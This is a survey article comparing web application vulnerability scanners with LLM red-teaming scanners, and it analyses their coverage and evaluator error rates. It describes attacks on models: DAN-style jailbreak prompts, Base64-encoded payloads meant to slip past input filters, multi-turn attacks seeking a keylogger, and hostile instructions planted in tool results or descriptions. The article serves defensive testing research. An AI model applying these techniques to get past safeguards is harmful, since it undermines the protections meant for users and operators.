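# Lessons from web vulnerability scanners for LLM red-teaming tools

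## How web scanners and LLM scanners work

A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches other software for security flaws with little or no human help. Scanners for web applications (software that people use through a browser, such as shops and banking sites) came into use in the early 2000s, and many security teams now run them routinely. Some teams are required to run them. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) names the payment card industry's data security standard as the best known of several that made scanning mandatory.

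Since 2023 a second kind of scanner has appeared, for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. An LLM scanner sends a model hundreds or thousands of prompts written to make it misbehave, judges the replies automatically and prints a score. This practice is called red teaming, after the military exercise in which one team plays the enemy. LLM scanners take much of their design from older security tools. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their scanner, *garak*, on Nmap, a 1997 program that discovers the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back.

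Researchers have spent about twenty years measuring what web scanners miss and what they wrongly report. How far their findings apply to LLM scanners depends on how similarly the two kinds of tool work.

### Web application scanners

A dynamic scanner (DAST, for dynamic application security testing) tests a running application through the pages a visitor sees and needs no access to the source code. Doupé and colleagues divide such a tool into three modules. The crawler starts from a few web addresses, follows links and redirects, and lists every page it reaches and every place where a page accepts input (form fields, parameters in the address, file uploads). The attacker module sends values to each of those inputs that are likely to trigger a particular flaw. The analysis module checks the returned pages for signs that an attack worked and passes its results to the other two modules.

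SQL injection is the standard example. Many applications store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer builds those commands by pasting in whatever the user typed. Doupé and colleagues planted this flaw in the login form of WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site they built to test scanners. A scanner's crawler finds the login page and records its username field. The attacker module then submits the form with a single quotation mark in that field. In SQL a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so the extra one makes the command invalid and the database returns an error. If the application prints that error on the page, the analysis module recognises the wording and treats it as a sign that the field is open to injection. The scanner then reports the address, the field and the input that triggered the error.

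The scanner infers the flaw only from an error message, though an attacker could go on to extract every user's password through the same field. This check would miss the same flaw on a site that shows only a generic "login failed" page. Scanners have other checks for that case, such as injecting a command that makes the database pause and then timing the reply. The error-message check could also raise a false alarm on a help page that quotes a database error.

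Doupé and colleagues point out that a weak attacker module might miss a flaw, but a scanner is certain to miss one that its crawler cannot reach. They therefore built obstacles for crawlers into WackoPicko: a form whose destination JavaScript assembles in the browser, a purchase that requires several steps in the right order, and a calendar in which each day links to the next without end.

A static analyser (SAST, for static application security testing) searches source code or compiled programs for flaws without running them. It either matches patterns that experts have written or traces how data could travel from, for example, a form field to a database command. It reports a file and a line number instead of a web address. It does not need to crawl the application because it has all the code, but it often cannot establish whether a suspicious line would ever run with hostile input. Interactive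 testing combines elements of static and dynamic testing, using sensors inside the running application to follow each input through the code while a person or a dynamic scanner uses the application.

### LLM scanners

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examines four of these scanners and finds that they share an architecture. Each test suite is made up of pairs of an attacker, which supplies prompts, and an evaluator, which checks whether the target's reply shows that the attack succeeded.

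The prompts can come from a fixed list that people wrote or collected earlier, or a second language model can write them during the test, from instructions and sometimes a description of the target. With a fixed list, every target gets the same prompts and the test is easy to repeat, but the list goes out of date as developers learn to defend against published attacks. Derczynski and colleagues warn that models' scores then go up while the list represents less and less of what happens in the world. Prompts written during the test can keep up better, but two runs of the same test no longer send the same attacks.

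Evaluators are similarly either string-matching or model-based. A string-matching evaluator searches the reply for certain words or patterns. For example, one family of garak's fixed prompts tells the model to play "DAN", a character who can "do anything now", and the corresponding evaluator looks for strings such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" in the reply. A model-based evaluator passes the reply to another model, which may be a small classifier trained to recognise toxic language or a general LLM with written instructions for judging. String matching takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it doesn't take meaning into account. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) show an exchange in which a keyword check scored a refusal as a successful attack, while an LLM judge classified the same reply correctly. In the version of garak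 they studied, 82% of the built-in evaluators were rule-based.

A single-turn attack is one prompt and one reply. In a multi-turn attack, an attacking model holds a conversation with the target and adjusts each message to the target's last answer. Brokman and colleagues trace a case in which the goal is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. After each answer, an evaluator model judges whether the attack has succeeded and whether the conversation should continue. The conversation ends when the evaluator reports a success or a set limit is reached. The evaluator's errors matter more here than in a single-turn attack, because they affect the attack as well as the score. If it wrongly reports a success, the conversation ends before the target has given anything away. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* reports 70–90% more successes with multi-turn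 attacks, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

### One garak probe, from prompt to score

In garak's vocabulary an attack is a probe and the check on the reply is a detector. (garak also has a component named "evaluator", which only applies the pass mark. Most writers use the word for both steps together.)

One group of garak's probes tests whether encoded text can slip past a filter on the model's input. According to garak's reference pages, the goal is to "make the model say an encoded payload". The payload may be a slur or a snippet of script of the kind that attackers plant in web pages. The probe encodes it, for example in Base64, which turns any data into a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, and prompts the model to decode it. By default, garak requests five replies to each prompt. The DecodeMatch detector checks every reply for the decoded payload, and DecodeApprox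 checks for a partial match. Detector scores run from 0.0 for no hit to 1.0 for a hit, and under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a hit.

With 100 prompts and five replies to each, the scan has 500 replies to score. If 40 of them are hits, garak prints FAIL and, beside it, the number of replies that passed, 460/500. A single hit is enough for a FAIL. The attack success rate (ASR) is 40/500, or 8%.

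Erez and colleagues write the general definition as

ASR(E) = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the i-th of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it, and E is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The E on the left-hand side is easy to overlook. The rate belongs to the model and the evaluator together, and a different evaluator can produce a different rate from exactly the same replies.

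The score also depends on what testers count. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, so garak's *Reporting* adds hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. For a prompt with n replies, c of which were hits, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the 40 hits again fall on 40 different prompts, hit@5 is 40%, but if they all fall on eight prompts that work every time, hit@5 is 8%. The plain ASR is 8% in both cases. Some testers instead count attack goals, scoring each achieved goal as one success however many attempts it took.

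### The tools in late 2026

Five open-source projects matter most here. The chipmaker NVIDIA makes garak, now at version 0.18. Its *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, some fixed and some adaptive, which can test a model alone or a complete application with its filters and tools. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, at version 1.2, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for human testers and a Python framework for building new attacks. It specialises in multi-turn attacks, and its scorers include true-or-false verdicts and graded scales.

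Giskard, made by a company of the same name, is now in its third version, which is a rewrite. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* explains that the user describes an AI agent in plain language and the scanner generates attacks to fit. promptfoo, whose acquisition OpenAI has announced, builds its attacks from plugins and strategies, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. Each plugin writes hostile inputs for one type of weakness, and strategies deliver them, for example in an encoding or over a long conversation. An LLM then grades the replies.

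Meta's *Introduction* to CyberSecEval 4 describes it as a benchmark suite, unlike the other tools. It measures how often a model writes insecure code, helps with cyberattacks, refuses harmless requests or follows hostile instructions inside text it is meant to treat as data (prompt injection). Other tests measure skills such as exploiting or patching a flaw. CyberSecEval has relied on an older technology, a static analyser with rules from Meta's security experts, to check the code that models write.

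These projects change quickly. Brokman and colleagues used garak 0.9, PyRIT 0.2 and Giskard 2.14 in the second half of 2024, and the error rates they measured apply to those versions.

### Which parts correspond

A web scanner's attacker module does the same job as an LLM scanner's attacks, and its response analysis corresponds to the LLM scanner's evaluator. Response analysis and the evaluator share a weakness because both rely on outward signs. The words "successfully jailbroken" in an answer, much like a database error on a web page, often accompany a real flaw but are not the flaw itself.

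LLM scanners have no counterpart to the web scanner's crawler. A web application has pages and fields, and when a crawler misses some of them, a tester can say which. A language model has one input that accepts any text. Derczynski and colleagues call its vulnerabilities an open class, impossible to list in full even for a single model, so a clean scan covers only the attacks in the suite. An application built around a model does have parts that could be listed, such as its tools and data sources, but Giskard and promptfoo rely on the user's written description of them, which promptfoo calls "the single most important part of your configuration". That description leaves out anything its author didn't think of, while a crawler can find pages that the site's owner had forgotten.

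A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developers may update it while people are using it. The username field in WackoPicko, by contrast, stays open to injection until somebody fixes the code, so one successful injection proves the flaw exists. This is why a web scanner reports a list of flaws, while an LLM scanner reports how often attacks succeed.

Success is harder to define for many LLM probes than for web attacks. Whether a stranger can run database commands through a login form is a technical fact that a tester can check by trying it. Some LLM probes also test for facts that can be checked. When a model recommends software packages, for instance, garak can look up whether they exist, since an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented name. Many other probes require a judgment. Whether a reply about household chemicals is harmful depends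 on what it contains, who is asking and what the operator allows. Derczynski and colleagues even argue that a model without a policy has no failure mode. The encoding probe supports their view, because a model that decodes Base64 on request has done what the user wanted, and this is a flaw only if it breaks a rule or creates a danger downstream. Promptfoo acknowledges that grading "can be subjective" and names an under-specified description of the application as the leading cause of false flags.

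### Counting errors

The same terms apply to both kinds of tool. A true positive is a real flaw that the tool reports, and a false positive is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. A false negative is a real flaw that the tool misses, and a true negative is a harmless case that it correctly does not report. Counting all four requires ground truth, an independent record of which flaws exist. For web scanners this is usually a list of planted flaws, and for LLM scanners it is usually a set of labels from people who read the model's replies.

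Here are invented figures for an evaluator that judges 1,000 replies, 100 of them really harmful:

| | Really harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags it | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Evaluator passes it | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the evaluator flags, here 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90/900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80/170, or 47%. A team can calculate precision by checking the findings it receives, but to calculate TPR it also needs to know what the tool missed. This is one reason Doupé and colleagues built their own test site. garak calls TPR "sensitivity" and 1 − FPR "specificity". It adjusts its confidence intervals for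 both where it has measured them, and otherwise calculates the intervals as if the detector were perfect.

The scanner in this example would report an ASR of 170/1,000, or 17%, when the true rate is 10%. In general, if p is the true share of harmful replies, the reported ASR is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). If the same evaluator is used on a second model that gives 10 harmful replies in 1,000, it flags 8 of those and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The reported ASR is then 10.7%, little more than a third lower than the first model's, although the true rate is 90% lower. Only 8 of the 107 flagged replies are harmful.

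## Tests on applications with planted flaws

The surest way to count the flaws a scanner misses is to plant them in a test application, but Doupé and colleagues considered easier options before they wrote WackoPicko. Teaching applications such as WebGoat weren't realistic enough, and vendors might have tuned their scanners to the better-known test sites. An old release of a real program has documented flaws, but it may also have undocumented ones, so it can't be used to measure a scanner's false negative rate.

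### Eleven scanners on WackoPicko

WackoPicko lets people register, upload photos, comment on each other's pictures, sign a guestbook and buy high-quality copies with discount coupons. Any visitor can reach ten of its sixteen flaws, and the other six require logging in. Five are forms of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser. Others let an attacker run commands on the database or the server, or read the server's files. Two are mistakes in the shop's rules: a customer can apply the same coupon repeatedly until the price reaches zero, and anyone with a paid photo's web address can open it without an account.

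The team ran eight commercial and three open-source scanners, priced from free to $32,500, at three levels of setup. At the first level, they gave the scanner only the address of the start page. At the second, they also gave it a working login. At the third, a person browsed the site through the scanner before starting the scan, visiting each vulnerable page, uploading a picture, buying a picture and applying a coupon.

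No scanner found more than six flaws at any level, and the eleven scanners together found eight. A group of students with average security skills found fifteen, missing only the one that left paid photos unprotected.

| Scanner | Flaws found at any level (of 16) | False positives: start page / login / guided | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | 6 | 1 / 7 / 4 | 14 |
| Webinspect | 6 | 215 / 317 / 297 | 13 |
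| Burp | 6 | 1 / 2 / 6 | 13 |
| N-Stalker | 6 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 13 |
| AppScan | 5 | 11 / 20 / 26 | 10 |
| w3af | 5 | 1 / 1 / 9 | 9 |
| Paros | 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 6 |
| Hailstorm | 4 | 3 / 11 / 3 | 6 |
| NTOSpider | 3 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 4 |
| Milescan | 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 |
| Grendel-Scan | 2 | 15 / 16 / 16 | 3 |

Doupé and colleagues scored scanners by giving each flaw points for how hard it is to detect and more points for how hard it is to reach at the level of setup used. A scanner that found everything from the start page would have scored 116. They warn that the points are subjective and specific to WackoPicko, and a small change in them would alter the top of the ranking. Only Burp found the command injection, which was worth four points. Burp would have ranked first if that flaw had been worth six.

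They also compared the scanners in a way that does not depend on how points are assigned. One scanner strictly dominates another if it finds every flaw the other finds, with the same setup or less, and does better on at least one flaw. No scanner dominates Burp or N-Stalker, so a buyer who picked the top scorer, Acunetix, would have missed some flaws that Burp found and some that N-Stalker found. Price was also a poor guide to performance. Burp cost £125, while AppScan, whose top price was the highest of any scanner, came fifth.

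### Where the scanners failed

Logins stopped most of the scanners. Five registered accounts without help (Webinspect created 127), but only Hailstorm then visited vulnerable pages behind the login. NTOSpider logged in as the administrator by guessing the username and password, both "admin". It didn't report the weak password, which suggests that it couldn't tell a successful login from a failed one.

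The scanners missed one flaw partly because of how the test was set up. WackoPicko gives administrators session numbers that go up by one each time, so an attacker can guess the next. A scanner can see these numbers only after logging in as an administrator, and the team withheld those credentials because nobody testing a real site would want a scanner to press the buttons that delete accounts.

The scanners did worse with uploads. WackoPicko files each photo in a folder named after a tag that the user types, and a tag beginning with "../../" lets an attacker overwrite files elsewhere on the server. No scanner uploaded a picture at the first two levels of setup. At the third, AppScan uploaded 324 and Webinspect 166, while faulty proxies or built-in browsers prevented Hailstorm, N-Stalker and NTOSpider from uploading any. N-Stalker still sent 4,704 requests to the vulnerable page in that run.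 AppScan and Webinspect missed the flaw too, so the failed uploads that Doupé and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation.

Scanners also missed flaws in forms with several steps. A comment on a photo is published only after its author confirms a preview, and the published comment is vulnerable to XSS although the preview is not. All the scanners could post comments after a person demonstrated the steps. Webinspect even posted a comment containing a working attack but did not report it. Most scanners probably stopped attacking the field because the preview page had made their test script harmless, and they treated that as the final result.

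No scanner worked out who is supposed to see which page. Member profiles on WackoPicko have a number in their web address, and a visitor who changes the number can read someone else's profile without logging in. Three scanners tried other numbers, and NTOSpider hit a valid one and received the profile. But it looked like any other profile page, with no error message or delay to mark it as a problem. Similarly, to recognise the flaws involving the paid photos and the coupon, a tester has to know that photos cost money and that a discount should apply only once.

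Burp found WackoPicko's command injection flaw by measuring response time. One WackoPicko page checks whether a password is in the dictionary by pasting it into a command that the server runs. The page never shows the command's output, but Burp injected an instruction that made the server contact itself a hundred times, and the reply came back much more slowly than usual. Without human guidance, the same scanner missed an XSS flaw in the public guestbook because it didn't recognise the multi-line comment box as an input field.

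Most of the false positives were supposed leaks of the server's file locations. To test for flaws in file handling, some scanners submit file names in every field they find, including those of the guestbook. WackoPicko published the guestbook entry, and the scanner later found its own text on the page and reported it as a leak. (A string-matching evaluator can make the same mistake when a model quotes the attack prompt while refusing it.) Some scanners also mistook ordinary links such as /users/home.php for locations on the server's disk. Because Webinspect made both mistakes, it reported 317 false positives at a level of setup where it found five planted flaws. Milescan reported no false positives, but it found only three flaws.

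### Later tests of web scanners

In *State of the Art*, also from 2010, Bau, Bursztein, Gupta and Mitchell ran eight scanners against old versions of real applications with well-documented flaws, an approach that Doupé and colleagues had rejected. Khalil (2018) reports in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* that these scanners did very well on leaked information and session handling, and found about half of the XSS and SQL injection flaws. They found very few cases of cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unintended request. Both studies found that scanners detect some classes of flaw far better than others, though the classes they tested only partly overlap.

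Khalil then repeated the WackoPicko test with newer tools: the open-source scanners Arachni, Skipfish, Vega, Wapiti and ZAP, and Burp's commercial edition for comparison. All six missed the eight flaws that all eleven scanners had missed in 2010. Five of the six registered accounts, Skipfish 364 of them, but none used an account to log in. Khalil infers that they created the accounts by accident while filling in every form they found. After a person demonstrated how to upload pictures and confirm comments, ZAP and Burp could do both. They still missed the flaws behind those steps, so reaching a page was not enough to find its flaws.

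Some results had improved, and most scanners now found the command injection. Burp, the only product in both studies, found eight flaws instead of six and no longer needed help with the guestbook. Its score on the 2010 scale doubled from 13 to 26, but that exaggerates its progress. Khalil used only two of the three levels of setup when she assigned points, so she gave Burp eight points for an XSS flaw behind a form built in Flash, a browser add-on for interactive content. Burp had found the flaw only after a person visited the page, which earns two points under the original scheme.

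Khalil also argues that scanners are bound to miss some flaws, because finding them all would mean solving the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop), which Alan Turing proved impossible. This rules out a perfect scanner, but it doesn't explain why the scanners missed these eight flaws, seven of which Doupé's students had found.

More recent tests have mostly changed the task. In *What All the PHUZZ Is About* (2024), every tool received the exact request that leads to the vulnerable page, so crawling no longer mattered. Phuzz, a research tool that also monitors the application's code as it runs, found 99% of the flaws, more than Burp, ZAP and Wapiti. Only seven of WackoPicko's sixteen flaws suited the comparison, so the 99% result leaves out more than half of them. Other researchers have built tools to address the gaps directly. *BACFuzz* (2025) presents one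 for finding broken access control, the class that includes the open profiles and the paid photos. The scanner in *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) chooses pages according to what a user would want to do on the site. It spends nearly 95% of its effort on the application's main functions, whereas Black Widow, an earlier research scanner, spent much of its effort on the login section.

The newest comparable figures come from *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (October 2026). The researchers divided two teaching applications, WebGoat and Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), into 200 test cases and scanned them with Burp. It flagged 91 cases, of which 70 were real, a precision of 77%. These figures don't measure how well Burp finds flaws involving access rules or coupons. The researchers also set DVWA to its lowest security level so that attacks would work reliably, and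 they used a 2023 version of Burp.

Logging in without human help remains a weak point. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of tools for automated attack testing, describes ZAP's login setup as "built around a human at a GUI". A tester can record a login for ZAP to replay, but an automated process that starts with only a web address has nobody to make the recording. The recording may also stop working if the login system changes.

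AI agents that attack a website the way a human tester does may do better at this, and at the coupon too, because language models are trained on a lot of text about how shops work. The EthiBench benchmark scores these agents' reports against 108 flaws that experts have annotated in deliberately vulnerable applications. It matches each reported flaw to at most one on the list, so an agent can't get credit twice for the same find. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, considers this much better than counting captured flags, the usual measure in hacking contests. But it cautions that the list may be incomplete and that the benchmark pastes the agent's report, unfiltered, into the grading model's instructions.

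### Planted flaws in LLM applications

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs garak, PyRIT, Giskard or promptfoo on an LLM application with planted flaws and counts how many are missed. Brokman and colleagues ran the scanners they studied on ordinary models, without a list of known flaws. They could therefore check whether the scanners judged replies correctly, but not which weaknesses the attacks missed.

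Several LLM applications with planted flaws are available as test targets. OWASP, the nonprofit behind WebGoat, lists vulnerable chat agents in its *AI Security References*, including MyLLMBank, MyLLMDoctor and Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, all made by the security company WithSecure. AI Goat is a chatbot with more than 50 attack scenarios and three levels of defence. *Insecure Agent Samples* is a set of small programs that show how developers misconfigure common agent frameworks.

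The most elaborate is FinBot, a simulated finance application run by several AI agents, which went live in April 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after a deliberately insecure web shop that OWASP maintains for training. Modalavalasa's *OWASP FinBot CTF* describes how an attacker can manipulate FinBot's assistant through indirect prompts, unsafe use of tools and broken authorisation.

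All of these applications are for teaching, which was the objection to WebGoat in 2010. FinBot shows why this matters. Open Agent AI Security's *finbot analysis*, an automated reading of the source code, reports that anyone can rewrite the agent's goals through the web address /admin/finbot/goals without logging in. Part of the evidence it quotes is a programmer's comment next to the flaw: "This is intentionally vulnerable". A tester would have to delete such comments before using FinBot to measure a tool that reads code. A scanner that attacked from outside wouldn't see the comment, but if it only exchanged messages with the agent, it would never send a request to that address.

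The closest AI equivalent to WackoPicko tests a different kind of scanner, one that checks Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard that lets LLM applications find and call outside tools, and anyone can run a server that offers such tools. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners, mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of twelve types of attack. Both scanners had limited success. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) used one set of servers with known vulnerabilities and another with none known, so it could count both misses and false alarms. It found that one existing scanner missed many flaws because it judged each tool by its description, while the flaws were in the code that carried out the request.

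*SkillSecurer* (2026) ran a similar test with skills, the packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. It planted hostile instructions in skill files and ran scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on them. It counted failed scans as misses and checked whether each alarm concerned the planted instruction or an unrelated part of the file. Without that check, a scanner that flagged every file would have had a perfect score.

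These three studies test tools that inspect what an agent installs or connects to. They show that the planted-flaw method works for AI software, but a buyer can't use their results to estimate how many of an application's weaknesses garak or promptfoo would find.

### Pages a crawler can't reach, and tools a prompt never triggers

A web scanner without a login reaches only the public part of a site. Similarly, an LLM scanner that sends single prompts to a chat endpoint tests how the model answers an anonymous user, but may never cause the application to open a customer's file, search its documents or call a payment tool. It may therefore miss weaknesses in those actions, which *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as "visible only at runtime and only through interaction". For this reason, the paper's scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses one module to test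 agents and another to try to make bare models misbehave.

How far current tools fall short depends on who sets them up. garak can test a complete application, and several tools now hold long conversations, so multi-step attacks are no longer the obvious gap. An application's use of tools and retrieved documents is harder to test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes promptfoo as running prompts "against model endpoints" from a configuration file. Promptfoo's vendor calls garak's coverage of agents "limited" and says its own product tests for tool misuse and access rights, but a vendor's comparison with a competitor is weak evidence.

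There is better evidence that the point of entry matters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They placed a byte-identical hostile instruction in either a tool's result or its description, keeping the task and the check for success the same. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 54.9% of cases when the instruction was in the result and 6.8% when it was in the description. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 8.8% and 74.6%. Moving the instruction changed which model appeared safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

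The effect varied widely between models. Testing only tool results, the more common practice, understated a model's worse rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points, and two models accounted for much of the average. The usual test was therefore nearly right for most models. A tester can't assume it will be for a new one, although a model's weaker side was somewhat predictable. Sakib and colleagues predicted it in one group of tasks from the other three and were right 76.9% of the time. The experiment compared models, not scanners, so it shows what a narrow scan could miss, but not that any particular product misses it.

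*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that, to succeed, an attack on an agent has to produce a specific function call with the correct arguments, while an attack on a chatbot only has to produce certain text. This can make scoring easier, because testers can check a log to see, for example, whether the agent sent money to the attacker's account.

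Doupé and colleagues counted the requests each scanner sent to each vulnerable page, to separate failures to reach a page from failures to detect its flaw. The equivalent for an LLM application would be to count how often a scan caused each tool to run and each document store to return something. A count of zero would mean that the scan had not tested that part at all, which an attack success rate can't show.

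### One application among many

Half of WackoPicko's flaws went undetected, but that proportion depends on which flaws the designers planted and doesn't apply to applications in general. In Khalil's study, ZAP found seven of WackoPicko's sixteen flaws, or 44%. On WAVSEP, a collection of 1,220 small vulnerable test cases without WackoPicko's complicated structure, it found just under 80%. The relation between missed flaws and false alarms can also reverse. In 2018, the scanners that found the most flaws on WackoPicko also raised the most false alarms, while the consultant Larry Suto had found that scanners that missed more flaws raised more false alarms. The two studies had no scanner or test application in common, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither is a general rule.

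Adding more applications helps only if they really differ. *VAST* (2026), which builds test environments for attacking agents, warns that rewriting the same scenario for another industry makes a collection look more varied than it is. Its developers also checked whether their scenarios ran the mechanisms they were supposed to contain, and withdrew seven topics as a result. Published solutions are another risk, because a language model may have read them in training. A tool that uses such a model could have an advantage on DVWA or WackoPicko even if nobody tuned it to them. According to *VAST*, the size of that advantage still has to be measured.

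## Checking LLM scanners' verdicts against human labels

People can read a language model's replies and decide whether each attack worked. Comparing their decisions with a scanner's verdicts shows how often its evaluator is wrong.

Brokman and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind in 2024 and published it at a workshop in 2025. They chose garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval from 15 scanners for their attack quality, frequent updates and active communities. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts on each of four models (Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o) and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. All four scanners made errors. In the worst result, garak misjudged 37% of the successful attacks of one type.

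The labeled data include 350 prompts from garak, 260 from CyberSecEval and, for PyRIT, 120 single prompts and 45 whole conversations. Brokman and colleagues left out every reply whose outcome was ambiguous. This made the labels more reliable, but it probably made the evaluators look more accurate than they are, since replies that are hard for a person to judge are likely to be hard for a program too. Some labels are a poor match for their category. The 80 labels for garak's code-generation attacks come partly from MalwareGen, which asks for malicious code, and partly from RealToxicityPrompts, which tests for offensive language.

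### Margins of error and missed attacks

Brokman and colleagues print a "margin of error" next to each attack success rate. The term here describes wrong verdicts by the evaluator, not uncertainty from sampling, as it does in polls. The largest margin is 26.4%, for a group of garak attacks on Command R that includes Goodside and Misleading. They write that this corresponds to the 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, but they give no formula for either number.

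The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. This group has 90 labelled prompts. Suppose 63 of the attacks succeeded and the evaluator missed 23 of them, with no false alarms. It would then be wrong on 23 of all 90 replies (26%) and on 23 of the 63 successful attacks (37%). The real counts may be different, because false alarms would add to the first percentage but not the second.

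The choice of definition matters in a later check of an LLM judge. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studies how language and tense affect a model's safety. Two experts labelled 270 replies, and the judge agreed with them on 234, or 86.7%. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and concludes that the judge is rarely too strict. But that rate is 10 wrong flags divided by all 270 replies, not just the harmless ones. The paper's reported precision of 94.4% implies that only about 75 replies were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of them. Similarly, the reported false negative rate of 9.6% is 26 misses divided by all 270 replies, but the judge missed about 13% of the real violations.

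Some of the margins in the 2024 comparison are too small to be right. The margin is 0.01% for PyRIT's single-prompt attacks on Command R, but 15.8% for the same attacks on Mistral Small. A single error in 120 labelled replies is already 0.8%. Nine of the 40 margins are 0.2% or less, and they look like fractions printed with a percent sign, in which case "0.2%" should be 20%.

If so, one of the paper's conclusions changes. Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable, and simple averages of the printed margins support this, at 8.1% for PyRIT and 8.8% for Giskard. If the nine small values are fractions, the averages become 12.3% and 11.2%, making Giskard's evaluators the most reliable. Both tools rely mainly on LLM evaluators, and both do better than garak and CyberSecEval on either reading.

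### How evaluators go wrong

The string-matching errors that Brokman and colleagues found are often trivial. A missing colon caused one, and in another the evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

According to garak's reference pages, its MitigationBypass detector searches each reply for phrases from a collection of old ChatGPT refusals and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The detector can therefore count a reply as a refusal when the model gives the harmful instructions but adds a familiar disclaimer, and it can report a successful attack when the model refuses in words that are not on the list. The second error should become more common as newer models refuse in new ways, unless somebody updates the list.

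According to 8kSec, a security training company, garak tests for prompt injection by looking for a marker string that the attack tells the model to print. A model that quotes the string while refusing to follow the instruction would fail the test. Garak checks for a pattern instead of the attack's effect, as web scanners did when they reported their own guestbook entries on WackoPicko as leaks.

CyberSecEval has a similar problem with code. Some of its rules flag any call to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. Such calls are a classic source of security holes, but the rules match only the function's name, so they also flag calls that are safe because the programmer has already made sure the text will fit. CyberSecEval's margins for code generation were between 18% and 20% on all four models, which Brokman and colleagues attribute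 to how ambitious it is to try to recognise unsafe code at all.

LLM evaluators' errors are harder to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the model had avoided the attack completely, but the evaluator missed this because it was checking for a particular safety mechanism. Giskard's design at the time made such mistakes easy. For most attacks, one LLM wrote a list of safety requirements and another judged the replies against it, so a badly chosen requirement could turn a good reply into a reported failure. Brokman and colleagues also found that small changes to the instructions for PyRIT's evaluators could change their performance considerably.

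Users may not be able to spot an evaluator's mistakes. Giskard recorded only the attacks that its evaluator counted as successful, so anyone who used it as supplied could check for false positives but not for false negatives. Brokman and colleagues had to change its code substantially to see the other attacks. garak kept a full record of prompts, replies and verdicts, so users can also judge old replies again with a different evaluator.

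### Same replies, different evaluator

Erez and colleagues did this on a large scale in March 2026. They ran 25 categories of attack from garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero and repeated each scan three times. They then evaluated the same attacks and replies in two ways, first with garak's own detectors, most of which match strings, and then with the model Grok-4.1, which they gave general instructions for deciding whether an attack had succeeded.

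The paper reports a total of 23,000 replies, but its appendix gives a limit of 1,800 per scan, so nine scans would yield at most 16,200. The number of different replies is even smaller, because a model at zero temperature gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt.

The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for Continuation to 97% for Misleading. The count of 22 may be slightly too high, because the paper's accuracy figures show that both evaluators judged at least 99% of replies to the Snowball attack correctly, so they can't have disagreed on more than 1.7% of them. The same reasoning rules out a disagreement above 5% for AV Spam Scanning. The overall finding doesn't depend on these two categories.

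Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, so Erez and colleagues gave the replies in the 22 categories to a third judge, GPT-5.2, which they call the verifier. It received the goal of the attack, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier verdicts. They defined accuracy as agreement with the verifier. By this measure, garak's own evaluators were 72% accurate and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate. GPT-4o (85%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (82%) also beat garak's evaluators. A majority vote of the three models scored 88%, slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

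| Category | What the attack tries to get | garak's default | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Leaked text after endless repetition | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Opinions on controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
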